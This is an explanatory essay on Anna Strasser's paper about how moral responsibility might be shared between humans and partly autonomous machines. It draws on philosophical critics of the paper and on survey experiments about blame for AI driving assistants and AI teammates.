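# Anna Strasser on distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions

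## The question Strasser asks and the problem behind it

*Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions* (2021) is a paper by the philosopher Anna Strasser about how to divide moral responsibility when a human and an artificial system bring about an outcome together. *AI and Ethics* accepted it in October 2021 and published it online that year, though it is usually cited as 2022. Strasser argues that if some machines are more than tools, and take part in interactions as social partners with a small degree of moral agency, then the human need not always carry the larger share of the responsibility.

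Strasser works on social cognition, the abilities agents use to understand and deal with one another, and on whether artificial systems can have modest versions of those abilities. According to *CV Anna Strasser 2023*, they founded the DenkWerkstatt Berlin, which organises philosophical events and publications, in January 2020, and became an associate researcher at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) Munich that autumn. Their interest in machines goes back to at least 2006, when they published a book, listed on PhilPeople, on the same subject as their doctorate. It introduced the notion of a "quasi-action" for machine behaviour that falls short of action in the philosopher's full sense.

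### Causal and moral responsibility

A storm can be causally responsible for a power cut, which means only that it contributed to the outcome. Nobody blames the storm. To be morally responsible for an outcome is to be a fitting target of praise or blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* draws the same distinction. It also sets aside an everyday use of the word in which "a responsibility" is an obligation, as when someone says that a rich country has a responsibility to help a poor one. Strasser's paper is mainly about praise and blame for what has happened.

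Humans, too, can be causally responsible for an outcome without being morally responsible for it. A driver whose well-kept brakes suddenly fail has helped to cause the crash, but few people would blame the driver for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions for moral responsibility that most accounts share. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, usually with some control over it. They must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences of their action. And they must have acted freely, without outside forces determining what they did. The driver lacked control over the crash and probably could not have known that the brakes would fail.

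These conditions concern responsibility on a particular occasion. To be responsible for anything at all, a being must first be what philosophers call a moral agent. Strasser's conditions for "full-fledged" moral agency are demanding: consciousness, free will, the ability to reflect, understanding, and the ability to process information together with a belief-desire-intention architecture. An agent with this architecture acts on what it takes to be true, what it wants and what it has decided to do.

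Someone who meets the whole list is not responsible for everything they do, because even an ordinary adult can have a good excuse. Strasser treats moral agency as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, and points to how people reduce or withdraw blame from one another. German criminal law, for example, treats a person as incapable of culpability if a serious mental disorder left them unable to recognise that an act was wrong or to act on that recognition.

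On the usual view, machines do not qualify as responsible agents in the first place, so they need no excuse. Present-day systems process information very well, so they meet that condition, but they are thought to have neither consciousness nor free will. Strasser accepts much of this view. They write that artificial agents are not alive, have no consciousness or emotions and cannot suffer, and they think machines are unlikely ever to acquire consciousness or emotions. If responsibility requires full moral agency, then artificial systems are excluded, whatever the particular machine or accident. A self-driving car that became ten times safer would be no closer to qualifying, because it would still lack consciousness and free will.

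Strasser cites the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh on this point. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019), he grants that technologies can have a kind of agency, since they act and decide, but assumes that they cannot act freely or be aware of what they are doing. On that assumption, it makes no sense to ask whether an AI system acted voluntarily or in ignorance. The system is "a-responsible", neither responsible nor irresponsible, and responsibility for what it does stays with the people who develop and use it.

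### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, argued that there are more and more cases in which no human can fairly take the blame, which is a problem for that arrangement.

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the way people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for the consequences of using a machine as long as it works as the manufacturer specified. If it does something outside the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. The operating manual marks the boundary, because the operator gains control by learning from it what the device will do. For simple objects, common knowledge can serve as the manual. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode and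 the user had no way to allow for it.

Responsibility in this scheme depends on control, and the argument for a responsibility gap is based on how control changes when machines learn.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had suitable control over it. They must have known the relevant facts, and they must have been able to decide freely and choose among alternatives in the light of those facts.
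2. A learning machine goes on changing after its release. The rules by which it acts come partly from what it meets in use, and the machine itself revises them.
3. The manufacturer therefore cannot predict or control what the machine will do in a given situation. The operator can't either, because no manual can describe behaviour that the machine has not yet learned.
4. So neither of them has the control that responsibility requires, and it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

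Much of Matthias's paper defends the second and third steps by describing how programmers lose control of what they build. In a conventional program, somebody wrote every line, so anyone with the right training can inspect the code and trace an error to a programmer's mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of many connections, not in a readable list of facts, so engineers have to infer what it contains by feeding it test inputs and watching the results. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, reduces control further when the system keeps learning while in use, because its designer has to let it make errors to learn.

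In one of Matthias's examples, the elevators in a large office building learn traffic patterns and adjust their own behaviour to cut waiting times. One day the system leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a business meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can say that the elevator had altered its own settings since installation. It may even be possible to prove mathematically that the system will eventually settle on the shortest overall waiting time, but nobody could use the proof to predict what it will do for one passenger on one afternoon. The building's management, which only ran the elevators as instructed, was no better able to foresee the problem, so apparently nobody is to blame for the damage.

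Matthias acknowledges that harm for which nobody is at fault is not new. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute radio delay, for example, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. The worry is that learning machines turn such exceptions into a large and growing class of cases. He thinks giving up these machines is unrealistic because simpler, more predictable ones cannot do the same work.

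Some version of the argument's first step is hard to dispute. The move from the third step to the fourth is more doubtful, since a company can know that its product will make some mistakes without knowing which ones. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the elevator company might be responsible for selling the system without a proper warning, but treats this as a separate point. Not all critics of the responsibility gap agree. The second step also covers fewer systems than it seems to, because it excludes networks that stopped learning before release. Such networks could still be opaque, and opacity alone can make behaviour hard to predict. Strasser relies on this point when saying that humans often cannot follow the internal processes of a trained network and so often cannot foresee what artificial agents will do.

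Matthias mostly writes as though the manufacturer and operator of a learning machine bear no responsibility, although he also allows that reduced control can reduce responsibility without eliminating it. Strasser restates the argument as the claim that neither producers nor users could be *fully* responsible. This version is more plausible, and a theory of shares needs it. If the humans keep part of the responsibility, it makes sense to ask how large that part is and what happens to the rest.

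The same cases often raise an older difficulty, the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible for what. The Stanford Encyclopedia's classic example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. The overdoses resulted from a combination of software errors, poor testing, bad interface design and inadequate follow-up of accident reports. Perhaps none of these would have been fatal without the others.

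There are too many candidates for blame in the problem of many hands and too few in a responsibility gap. One response to both is to say that responsibility is "distributed". Coeckelbergh thinks this is a good conceptual answer to the problem of many hands but does not settle how to distribute responsibility in practice. Some parties may be more responsible than others, investigators may not know everything that each contributed, and some will have an interest in hiding their part. Strasser's paper takes up the question of how to distribute responsibility, but while Coeckelbergh distributes it only among humans, Strasser asks whether a machine could share it.

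### What Strasser asks, and what they assume

Strasser notes that when people reduce someone's responsibility, it is often unclear who should receive the "left-over" part. Suppose a human and a machine act together and the human has a good excuse, such as being unable to foresee what the machine would do. Matthias already attributes the faulty behaviour to the machine and not to its designer or operator. But attributing behaviour to a machine falls short of blaming it, and Matthias does not go that far. Strasser explores whether anyone could be justified in blaming the machine.

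Strasser asks how responsibility should be divided between humans and machines, given that some artificial systems are social interaction partners and some of those are also minimal moral agents. She also asks whether the machine should ever bear the larger share. She raises this second question against a widespread intuition that humans should in principle bear more. The intuition has an obvious basis, since humans build the machines and start the interactions.

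Strasser openly assumes everything after "given that". They "presuppose" that some artificial agents qualify as a new kind of social interaction partner, and that a gradualist view of moral agency applies to some of them. On this view, moral agency comes in degrees or kinds and need not involve consciousness. Strasser gives some reasons for the first assumption and mentions several philosophers who have developed versions of the second, but does not try to prove either, and declines to discuss in detail whether artificial systems can be moral agents at all.

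Accepting one of these assumptions does not commit anyone to the next. Strasser gives animals as an example of beings that can be social agents without necessarily being moral agents. A moral agent may also have an excuse on a particular occasion and so bear no responsibility for what happened. A machine would therefore have to be a social agent, a moral agent and without an excuse before it made sense to discuss the size of its share. Strasser also assumes, in a single sentence, that the abilities of artificial and human agents can be meaningfully compared. Without that assumption, there would be no way to say which partner was better placed to prevent a harm.

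Neither paper refutes the other's starting point, because Coeckelbergh assumes that only humans can be responsible and Strasser assumes the opposite. Coeckelbergh leaves open whether machines lack responsibility for deep metaphysical reasons or only by social convention. Strasser's conditional could also be true even if no existing machine meets its condition. Strasser calls their own example of an artificial driving instructor "quite fictional at this stage" and applies the conclusion to future interactions.

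People who debate whether machines can be moral agents often stop once they have an answer. Strasser asks what would follow if the answer were yes. She complains that accounts of moral agency as a matter of degree have so far had too little effect on how people assign responsibility.

Strasser's answer to the second part of the question is a qualified yes. Based on what each partner can do in the interaction, a human who cannot anticipate the machine's behaviour and processes information more slowly may deserve the smaller share of responsibility. Existing social and legal arrangements rule this out because they treat every machine as a tool. Strasser concludes that one could defend distributed responsibility between humans and machines only if those arrangements came to distinguish machines that are partners from those that are not.

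## When a machine is a partner and not a tool

Lawmakers who wanted to treat partners differently from tools would need a way to tell them apart. Strasser offers a test, but passing it only shows that a machine is a social agent. Whether it is also a moral agent, and whether it has an excuse, are separate questions. A dog can read its owner's gestures and play its part in a game of fetch, but hardly anyone thinks it can do wrong in the way its owner can.

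Strasser also holds that only social agents can be moral agents. To count as a social agent, a machine must use socio-cognitive abilities to contribute to a two-way exchange of social information, and it must be able to influence the outcome of the interaction.

Strasser thinks machines could do this partly because researchers already use artificial agents in experiments on human social cognition. If dealing with a machine were nothing like dealing with a person, such experiments could not teach anyone about people. This is rather weak evidence, because psychologists have also learned a lot about people from shapes that took no part in any exchange. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and a circle, and most viewers described characters chasing or bullying one another. Strasser also points out that the Western habit of restricting social life to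 living things is not universal, and gives Shinto and animism as exceptions. That is a reason to keep an open mind, but it doesn't show that any particular machine qualifies as a partner.

### The least that joint action requires

Strasser's main example of a social interaction is joint action, such as two people carrying a sofa downstairs. Michael Bratman's demanding account of joint action requires the partners to share an intention, respond to each other as they act, and have common knowledge of what they are doing, so that each knows it and knows that the other knows. Small children probably don't meet these conditions, yet a toddler and a parent can build a tower of blocks together.

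Strasser argued in *From tools to social agents* (2020) that the minimal conditions for joint action are agency and coordination, and that partners can meet them in different ways. One partner might anticipate what the other will do by consciously thinking about their intentions, while the other computes a prediction. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and it allows for "asymmetric" joint actions, in which the partners have quite different abilities.

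Donald Davidson set demanding conditions for agency. He held that to act intentionally is to act on a belief and a desire that together make sense of the action, and that nobody can have just one or two beliefs. Someone who intends to pour a cup of coffee must also believe that coffee is a liquid, that liquids pour, and many other connected things. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance* (2023), answer that this may describe a mature human mind but makes it hard to see how anyone acquires one. Each infant, like our ancestors, would have to leap from having no intentions to having a whole system of beliefs and desires. The change looks gradual in both cases, so there should be agents in between.

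This is a good argument that agency comes in degrees, but it doesn't yet show that any machine has agency, since an infant usually develops into a full agent and a driving assistant doesn't. For machines, Strasser and Wilby rely on the fact that some systems act with a degree of autonomy, learn from experience and react to social cues. They also accept Bratman's point that collaborators must both intend the result. Two cooks making a hollandaise sauce aren't really collaborating if one of them is stirring at gunpoint. A kitchen robot isn't coerced, but a theory of minimal agency still has to explain whether it intends in any sense to make the sauce.

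Coordination means fitting one's contribution to the partner's. In a talk, *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?* (2024), Strasser divides it into anticipating the partner, a sense of commitment, and sharing information or a model of the world. For anticipation, Strasser borrows Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly's notion of minimal "mindreading", which needs neither words nor conscious reasoning. For example, an agent could predict where someone will reach for a cup by tracking where that person last saw it, without understanding what a belief is.

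The minimal sense of commitment comes from John Michael and colleagues. Ordinarily, one partner expects the other to do their part, and the other feels motivated to do it. Either the expectation or the motivation can occur alone, and Strasser counts one as enough. In the most minimal case, only the human has any sense of commitment, so commitment places no condition on the machine. Whether the machine is a partner then depends on its agency, its ability to anticipate, and the information it exchanges.

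### Moral agency in degrees

A machine could meet all these conditions and still be incapable of doing wrong. To get from these conditions to moral agency, Strasser relies on three accounts by other philosophers that recognise lesser grades of moral agency, but does not choose between them.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, meaning that it responds to its surroundings by changing its state, can change state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which it does so. They count it as a moral agent if its actions can also do good or harm. Matthias's elevator seems to qualify. It answers calls, can move empty cars around on its own, and revises its rules for doing both. It can also do harm, since it made an executive miss a meeting.

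It is less clear that this helps Strasser. Floridi and Sanders think such an agent can be accountable for harm, in the sense of being its source, without being responsible for it. A machine that is a moral agent only in this sense bears no share of the responsibility. The elevator would also be a moral agent without being much of a social agent, which Strasser's scheme does not allow.

James Moor's classification begins with machines that merely have an ethical impact. Implicit ethical agents rank above these. Their designers have built good behaviour into them, as with a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can represent ethical considerations and reason from them. Strasser equates this grade with full moral agency, including consciousness and free will, but Moor puts full ethical agents in a separate category above it. The difference matters because Strasser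 needs an agent that is explicit but not full, one that could take moral considerations into account without being conscious.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen grade machines by their autonomy and their sensitivity to moral values. A machine with little of either has only "operational" morality, because its designers settled the moral questions in advance. A machine has "functional" morality once it can itself assess some of what matters morally in a situation. A car that brakes for anything in the road would have only operational morality. One that weighed the risk to a cyclist against the risk to its passenger would have a weak form of functional morality.

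Carissa Véliz (2021) makes the most direct challenge to all such gradations in *Moral zombies*. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but experiences nothing. Véliz argues that such a being could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms are zombies of a functional kind. In her view, algorithms lack sentience, the capacity to feel, and therefore cannot understand what it means to inflict pain on someone, so they cannot be morally responsible. If Véliz is right, making a machine more autonomous or more sensitive to values brings it no closer to responsibility.

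Véliz cannot plausibly require experience of the very harm in question, because people born unable to feel physical pain can still be to blame for hurting others. But those people have suffered in other ways, unlike a machine that feels nothing. A gradualist could reply that responsibility requires only the ability to recognise that an act is wrong and to act on that recognition, which is roughly the test in German criminal law. The two sides would then disagree about whether a machine that reliably labels acts as wrong recognises that they are wrong. Strasser and Wilby grant that current artificial systems, "intuitively at least", cannot have moral agency, since it makes little sense to blame a computer morally for breaking down during an important task.

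### Cars and navigation apps

Strasser applies the social part of the test to vehicles by asking who can intervene. An "in-the-loop" vehicle is under the driver's total control, so it is a tool and can be at most causally responsible for an accident. With an "on-the-loop" vehicle, both the human and the machine can intervene and affect the outcome, and Strasser thinks such cases can be a new type of social interaction. With an "out-of-the-loop" vehicle, the human can only start it. Strasser says this is not a social interaction either, because the human contributes too little, although people would still hold the human responsible for starting it if something went badly wrong.

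So a more capable machine is not always more of a partner. A car that shares the driving could be a partner, but it would stop being one if it improved enough to need no help. This makes sense for a theory of joint action but is awkward for a theory meant to fill responsibility gaps. The gap is likely to be widest where humans can do least, as with Matthias's stranded executive, who did little more than press a button. In such cases, the machine would not count as a partner under Strasser's proposal.

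Being able to intervene can't be enough either. Anti-lock brakes intervene when a driver brakes too hard, and nobody thinks of them as social partners. By Strasser's definition, an on-the-loop car would also need some socio-cognitive ability, such as anticipating what the driver is about to do. Strasser says little about whether actual cars have such an ability.

Navigation apps fail the test for a different reason. Strasser classes Google Maps as a tool because the human makes the final decision and the app has no obvious way to intervene, even though people who get lost often say it was the app's fault. A driver who ignores good directions is entirely responsible, but when a driver follows bad ones, people tend to blame the company that made the app.

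Strasser allows for two borderline cases. One is an app that nudges its user by changing how the choices appear, and so influences the decision itself. Strasser suggests that future systems of this kind might be more than tools. Such systems may already exist, since an app that highlights one route and shows the others in grey is arguably nudging its user. The other case is a user who decides beforehand to defer to the system's authority. Strasser places this between tool use and social interaction, but does not think it a good example of a partnership, because the system's influence still depends on the human's earlier decision. But the driver of an on-the-loop car also made an earlier decision, to switch the system on. The car differs because it can then act without waiting for the driver to accept its advice.

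### How people judge a driving assistant

People do not seem to draw the line where Strasser does. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 online participants to read one short story each. In the story, a driver reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car, which has priority, approaches from the right. The driver's car has an AI assistant that is either active or inactive and communicates by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The driver avoids a crash in some versions but not in others. The assistant only supplies information, so by Strasser's test it is a tool like the navigation app.

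Participants rated how far they agreed with statements about responsibility, on a scale from −100 to 100. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. Whether it was active made a large difference:

| | Crash | Crash avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's rating, active compared with inactive assistant | 28 points lower | 43 points lower |
| Assistant's rating, active compared with inactive | 47 points higher | 137 points higher |
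| Active assistant compared with its driver | 68 points lower | roughly equal |

Yet participants strongly agreed, in every version, that the assistant was a tool. In a follow-up with 194 participants, the researchers replaced the assistant with a warning device that had no AI. Whether the device was active had no statistically significant effect on how participants rated the driver or the device. Longin and colleagues conclude that even the most basic AI assistant leads people to divide responsibility in a way that an ordinary tool does not.

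This somewhat overstates what happened in the crash version. With the assistant inactive, the driver's average rating was 18 points lower after a crash than after an avoided one, so it was at most 82. The inactive assistant's rating was 143 points below the driver's, and being active raised it by 47, to −14 at most. On the whole, participants still disagreed that the active assistant was responsible for the crash, but less firmly than when it was inactive. The contrast with the non-AI device is also less sharp than it sounds. The follow-up had half as many participants as the crash part of the main study and left out the avoided crash, where AI made the most difference. Even in the follow-up, the driver's average rating was about 17 points lower when the device was active.

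The active assistant's rating was 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the cars collided. Strasser describes the opposite pattern in people who use tools: they take credit for success and blame the tool for failure. Both could be true, because a lost driver has a motive to blame the map, while the participants were judging somebody else's driving. Longin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that human advisers also tend to receive more credit than blame.

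The size of the outcome effect is a reason to doubt these judgments. The two endings differed in whether the driver managed to avoid the other car, and it would be odd if the assistant's true share of responsibility depended so heavily on that. Ratings of causal influence followed the same pattern, so some participants may have meant only that the assistant contributed. And if participants believed that a mere tool can't be responsible, their answers were inconsistent. Strasser could reasonably cite the experiment as evidence that sharing responsibility with a machine would not strike people as absurd. But it is poor evidence that machines are partners, since people gave a share to a device that fails Strasser's own test.

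### Between tool and partner

Some philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, which starts from conscious experience, quote Strasser's definition of a partner and find it too thin. They think no present machine could pass a proper test of partnership. They accept that a human and a machine can pursue a shared goal, and that the machine can find solutions nobody anticipated. In their example, a solar-powered rover on an unknown planet keeps taking detours through the shade. Months later, scientists discover unknown energy fields and realise that the sunlit route would have drained the rover's power. These critics consider the rover a partner in a weak sense, but still a tool.

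Social partnership in their strong sense requires more. Partners can betray each other, because each expects the other not to treat them merely as a means. A partner must therefore be something one could treat as an end in itself, Kant's term for what matters in its own right, not only for its usefulness. A user cannot give a machine this status by becoming attached to it. The critics leave open whether a machine could ever have it, but doubt that one could without being conscious.

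John Searle holds a related view, that intentions and consciousness are biological phenomena. Strasser and Wilby suggest in reply that biology may be just one way of realising agency. This is reasonable for abilities, because if a machine can predict what its partner will do, it hardly matters whether it uses neurons. But being an end in itself is a moral status, not an ability, so multiple realisation does not obviously apply to it. A better reply might be that Strasser doesn't need partnership in the strong sense. Whether a machine matters for its own sake affects how others may treat it, while its responsibility concerns what it does. The disagreement would then be partly about the word "partner", and the critics would still need to explain why a partner in the weaker sense cannot bear blame.

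In later work, Strasser no longer treats tool and partner as the only two options. *Quasi-Sociality* (Strasser and Schwitzgebel 2023) suggests that some present or future conversations with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are neither mere tool use nor properly social. Future models might be "junior participants" in asymmetric joint actions. In a 2024 talk, Strasser explains that a quasi-social interaction draws on the human's social skills, and that the machine has features that make the human's social reactions more than a metaphor. Strasser is not expressing enthusiasm for chatbots, and told the audience, "I don't want to have conversations with LLMs".

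Franda and Sansò, in *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents* (2025), accept quasi-sociality for young children and animals but not for machines. Children and animals lack some of an adult's cognitive abilities, but they have emotions, which help them connect with others. Franda and Sansò propose that artificial systems are "non-social agents", which act with purpose but cannot enter genuine social relations. Strasser agrees that machines have no emotions, so the dispute is over whether social interaction needs them. Franda and Sansò give chatting and trading as examples of apparently social actions. Their objection is fairly convincing for friendly conversation but weaker for trading, since two strangers can do business without any emotional connection. If the objection succeeds, Strasser's argument fails at its first step, before the question of moral agency arises.

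Strasser sees a problem with simply adding one category between tools and social agents, because some machines may still fall between the new category and either of the old ones. The talk therefore ends with a scale that runs from mere tool use, through social interactions with machines, animals and infants, to interactions between adults. In *Inbetweenism*, Strasser (2026) develops this approach into a framework with a wide variety of intermediate categories. She objects that the old dichotomy pushes people towards the extremes of crediting machines with too much or denying them everything.

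More categories leave smaller gaps between them and probably describe the machines better. They also complicate the 2021 paper's conclusion that social and legal arrangements should separate partners from tools. With many grades in between, lawmakers would have to decide at which grade a machine begins to bear a share of responsibility, or let the share increase gradually from zero.

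## How the shares are set

Before asking how large a machine's share could be, Strasser looks at how people divide responsibility among themselves and finds two kinds of reasons for giving one partner a larger share than the other.

Interaction-related criteria concern what each partner can do in the interaction. One partner may be better at anticipating the other's behaviour or foreseeing the consequences, or may have more actions to choose from and more chances to step in. These advantages give that partner more influence over the outcome. Strasser thinks that partners who are about equally able should share responsibility equally, and that otherwise the more able partner should bear more.

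Socially constructed responsibility relationships determine who is responsible before anyone has acted. Parents are responsible for their children, and superiors for their employees. Users and manufacturers are held responsible for tools in the same way.

If a father and his five-year-old daughter are making pancakes and a towel left beside the stove catches fire, the father has the larger share of responsibility. He could foresee that a towel might burn, and he could have moved it or turned off the gas. He is also her parent. Strasser thinks these two kinds of criteria, ability and standing relationship, usually agree because the relationship reflects the usual difference in ability. Sometimes they conflict, as when a child happens to have a skill that the adult lacks at that moment. Strasser thinks the relationship should then count for more, so the father would still be mainly responsible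 even if his daughter had smelled smoke first.

Strasser argues that in some abilities the machine resembles the adult and the human resembles the child, even though the machine's agency is more limited. An artificial system may store and process far more data than its human partner, and may react before the human has worked out what is going on. The human often cannot predict what the system will do. Yet the existing arrangements hold only humans responsible.

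### The driving lesson

Strasser illustrates the conflict with a driving lesson. A learner and an instructor drive together, using the car as a tool, and the instructor takes over when the learner can't handle a situation. If something goes wrong, the instructor's greater skill and the standing relationship between teacher and student are both reasons to give the instructor the larger share of the responsibility.

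Strasser suspects that if an artificial system did the instructor's job, an assessment of abilities would give much the same result, with the larger share of responsibility on the instructor's side. But under existing arrangements, people can't assign any responsibility to a machine. They can only assign it to a human, such as the learner or someone at the manufacturer, or admit that there is a responsibility gap.

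Replacing the human driving instructor with a system is meant to change only what kind of thing the instructor is, but it changes more than that. A human instructor has agreed to look after the learner and understands what it would mean to kill a cyclist. If part of the instructor's responsibility comes from these facts, a system that matches the instructor's driving doesn't automatically take on that part.

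### Testing the argument

Strasser does not number the steps of the argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. When partners act together, their shares of responsibility should follow their ability to influence the outcome.
2. Some artificial partners exceed their human partners in the relevant abilities.
3. The arrangements that hold only humans responsible were made for tools, so they are no good reason to ignore a partner's abilities.
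4. In some interactions, therefore, the machine's share may be larger than the human's.

All of this still presupposes that the machine is at least a minimal moral agent.

The link between responsibility and ability is plausible, but it can hold only when other things are equal. A learner who deliberately steers at a cyclist is more to blame than an instructor who brakes half a second late, even though the instructor has more control over the car. Strasser mentions intent as a factor in debates about responsibility but doesn't build it into the shares. The omission matters little for ordinary accidents, in which nobody meant harm.

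The claim that machines exceed humans in the *relevant* abilities is much more doubtful. Strasser raises the objection that a minimal moral agent has met lower requirements than a human, so perhaps it deserves less responsibility. Strasser replies that these lower requirements can't be the only thing that counts, because the machine is superior in other ways. But the conclusion depends on how to weigh the lower requirements against that superiority, which Strasser leaves open.

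Speed and memory don't give a machine moral understanding. A teenager usually has faster reactions than their grandparent, but that doesn't make the teenager more responsible. Véliz objects that no amount of processing makes up for a lack of sentience. One can doubt that speed and memory add to responsibility without requiring sentience, since even a gradualist would presumably want the machine to have some grasp of what makes a collision bad. Strasser could answer that speed matters once both partners have that grasp. If two drivers both understand that they mustn't hit a pedestrian, the one who had time to brake is more to blame for not braking. This is a good answer, but it means that speed can only increase a share the machine already has for some other reason.

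Strasser does not address a further difficulty about unpredictability. If a human could not have predicted what the machine would do, the human has an excuse, but it doesn't follow that the machine is more to blame. When two strangers collide in a dark corridor because neither could predict the other's movements, both have an excuse, and neither excuse makes the other person more to blame. Strasser observes that unforeseeable environmental factors also reduce a person's responsibility. If the factor is ice on the road, we don't blame the ice for the rest. A minimal moral agent, unlike ice, is eligible for blame, but blaming it would still require a reason to do with the machine itself, perhaps that it could have foreseen the crash or predicted what the human would do.

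We could infer the machine's blame from the human's excuse if responsibility came in a fixed amount, so that whatever one partner lost the other had to gain. Strasser questions a related idea, writing that it is not clear whether responsibility can be divided "like a pizza", with the number of people determining the size of each slice. Two people who plan and commit a murder together may each be fully responsible, and recruiting a third wouldn't make the first two any less so. Yet Strasser also speaks of "leftover" responsibility that a machine might take on, which seems to treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided.

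Strasser could drop the fixed total and keep the conclusion, because a "larger share" might just mean that the machine is more responsible than the human. An excellent excuse for the human would then be enough to give the machine the larger share, provided the machine bore some responsibility, however little. But this version would do little to fill a responsibility gap. If the human is barely responsible and the machine only slightly more so, most of the blame people wanted to assign is still unassigned.

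Strasser lets parenthood outweigh a child's momentary skill, and so needs to explain why existing arrangements for machines should carry less weight. Strasser's reason is that parenthood reflects how abilities are usually distributed between adults and children, while the arrangements for machines treat every machine as a tool and so ignore what a machine can do as a partner. A child who is more capable than its parent is an exception, but a machine that reacts faster than its driver does so every time.

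This is a fair distinction, but some standing relationships never reflected ability, including one on Strasser's own list, between superiors and employees. The director of a hospital may know nothing about surgery and still be responsible for some of what goes wrong in the operating theatre, because the director hires the surgeons and decides how many hours they work. Companies that build machines, and people who choose to use them, are in a similar position. Strasser does not discuss this kind of case. It is a reason to keep the human share large however clever the machine becomes, though it doesn't refute Strasser's view outright, since the surgeon remains responsible too.

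Strasser agrees that humans keep some responsibility that arises before the interaction. People should be vigilant, even suspicious, towards artificial agents before dealing with them, and may be obliged to acquire expertise, much as people already need a licence to drive an ordinary car. Strasser adds that such considerations may support restricting the production of certain systems, such as killing drones.

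This duty restores much of the human responsibility that unpredictability removed. A driver who never bothered to learn what the assistance system does can hardly use surprise at its behaviour as an excuse, just as a drunk driver can't use slow reactions as one. But a user can study an opaque neural network diligently and still not know what it will do next. Strasser's case is therefore most convincing when the human has learned what they could about the machine, had good reason to rely on it, and still could not have foreseen the harm.

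### How people divide the blame

Surveys are relevant because Strasser takes the criteria for dividing responsibility from existing practice, and experiments can show whether people apply them to machines. However, surveys can't settle how people *ought* to divide responsibility.

Tsirtsis, Gomez Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024), in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, showed 50 online participants 16 simulated commutes in which a human and an AI shared a car and failed to reach the office on time. The human had information about road closures and the AI about traffic jams, but neither could foresee accidents. At some point the AI asked who should drive the rest of the way, and the human decided. The commutes came in pairs in which the same things happened, but the opposite decision would have got them there on time in only one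 of the two. Participants rated the responsibility of the human and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

Participants held the human more responsible than the AI on average. They also blamed the human more for a decision that was bad given what the human knew at the time. The human's rating was about 6.5 points higher when the opposite decision would have worked, but the uncertainty was large, with a 95% interval from just below zero to almost 14.

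The researchers then compared several ways of predicting the average ratings for each commute, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect fit:

| Prediction based on | Human's rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in control of the car | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| The researchers' own model | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Their model for ratings of the human combined how much one would have expected the opposite decision with whether that decision would have succeeded. So on average, participants judged the human much as Strasser recommends, by what the human could know and choose. They seem to have judged the AI by how much of the driving it did, which is closer to causal responsibility. But participants differed a lot. Time in control best predicted ratings of the human for 21 of the 50 participants, and the full model did so for only three. Ratings of the AI varied little from one commute to another.

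The results also don't fit well with the idea that responsibility is a fixed total divided between the human and the AI. When the human had made a bad decision, the human's responsibility rating rose, but the AI's average rating didn't change. The researchers' model for the AI included the assumption that its responsibility would rise as the human's fell, and that model did worse than one that only counted how long the AI drove.

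Other researchers have asked participants to divide a fixed total of responsibility. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake while processing loan applications, such as discriminating against applicants. The story did not indicate which member was at fault. One member was always human, and the other was either an AI system or a second human. On a 100-point scale, the human received between 7 and about 14 points more when the partner was an AI than when it was another human, even when participants had to imagine that they were the human. In three of the four studies, the human with an AI partner received more than half of the total, with averages between 56 and 66.

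This result can be consistent with that of Longin and colleagues, who found that an active AI assistant lowered the driver's responsibility. They compared having an AI with not having one, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague. Both results make sense if an AI reduces its partner's blame, but by less than another person would.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to autonomy. Participants regarded the AI as less free to act independently, and in the study that measured this perception, it accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. How much of a mind they attributed to the partner, including the ability to tell right from wrong, did not explain the effect. This partly supports Strasser's view, because it suggests that people can divide responsibility without first asking whether the machine has a mind like theirs. Their perception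 of the AI as less autonomous is unfavorable to her view. The stories did not describe an AI that was faster or better informed than its colleague, so they didn't test the case Strasser cares about. The researchers suggest that the effect might reverse if an AI had broad authority. They did not preregister the studies, and every story was about bank loans.

Working with a machine can also change how much control people *feel* they have. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense*, Le, Burke and Bayliss asked people to stop a growing circle before it turned red, either alone or with a virtual partner called Bobby that could also stop it. Bobby was a program set to respond on 30% of trials. In the first experiment, with 123 people in the analysis, participants rated their control at 69 out of 100 when alone and 63 when working with Bobby. In the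 second, with 102 people, the ratings were 72 and 62. Telling participants that Bobby was only watching made no clear difference, so the lower ratings apparently depended on Bobby being able to act.

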